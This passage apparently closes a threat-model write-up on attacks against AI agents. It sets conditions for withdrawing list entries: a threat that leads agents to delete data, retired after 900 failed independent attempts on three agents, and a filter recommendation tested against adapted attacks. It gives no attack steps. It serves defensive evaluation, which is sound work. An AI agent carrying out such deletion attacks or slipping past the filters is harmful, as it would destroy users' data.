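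| Teams find more threats with the list | None | A trial against STRIDE alone |

Conditions for withdrawing an entry:

- The deletion threat comes off the list if independent testers make 300 attempts on each of three widely used agents without a success.
- The filter recommendation goes if an independent test with adapted attacks finds a reduction of less than 10 percentage points, or if no setting keeps the rejection of genuine notes below 5 percent without losing the benefit.
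- Any other threat moves to an archive once developers have fixed the weakness behind it and two separate teams have failed to reproduce the attack.

Next check: 7 April 2027, or within a month of a major change to the tested model or agent.

The conditions for withdrawal matter most because they counteract Herley's ratchet. Nine hundred failed attempts at deletion would be a good reason to withdraw the entry and direct readers' attention to something else. The author can restore it if a later attack succeeds.
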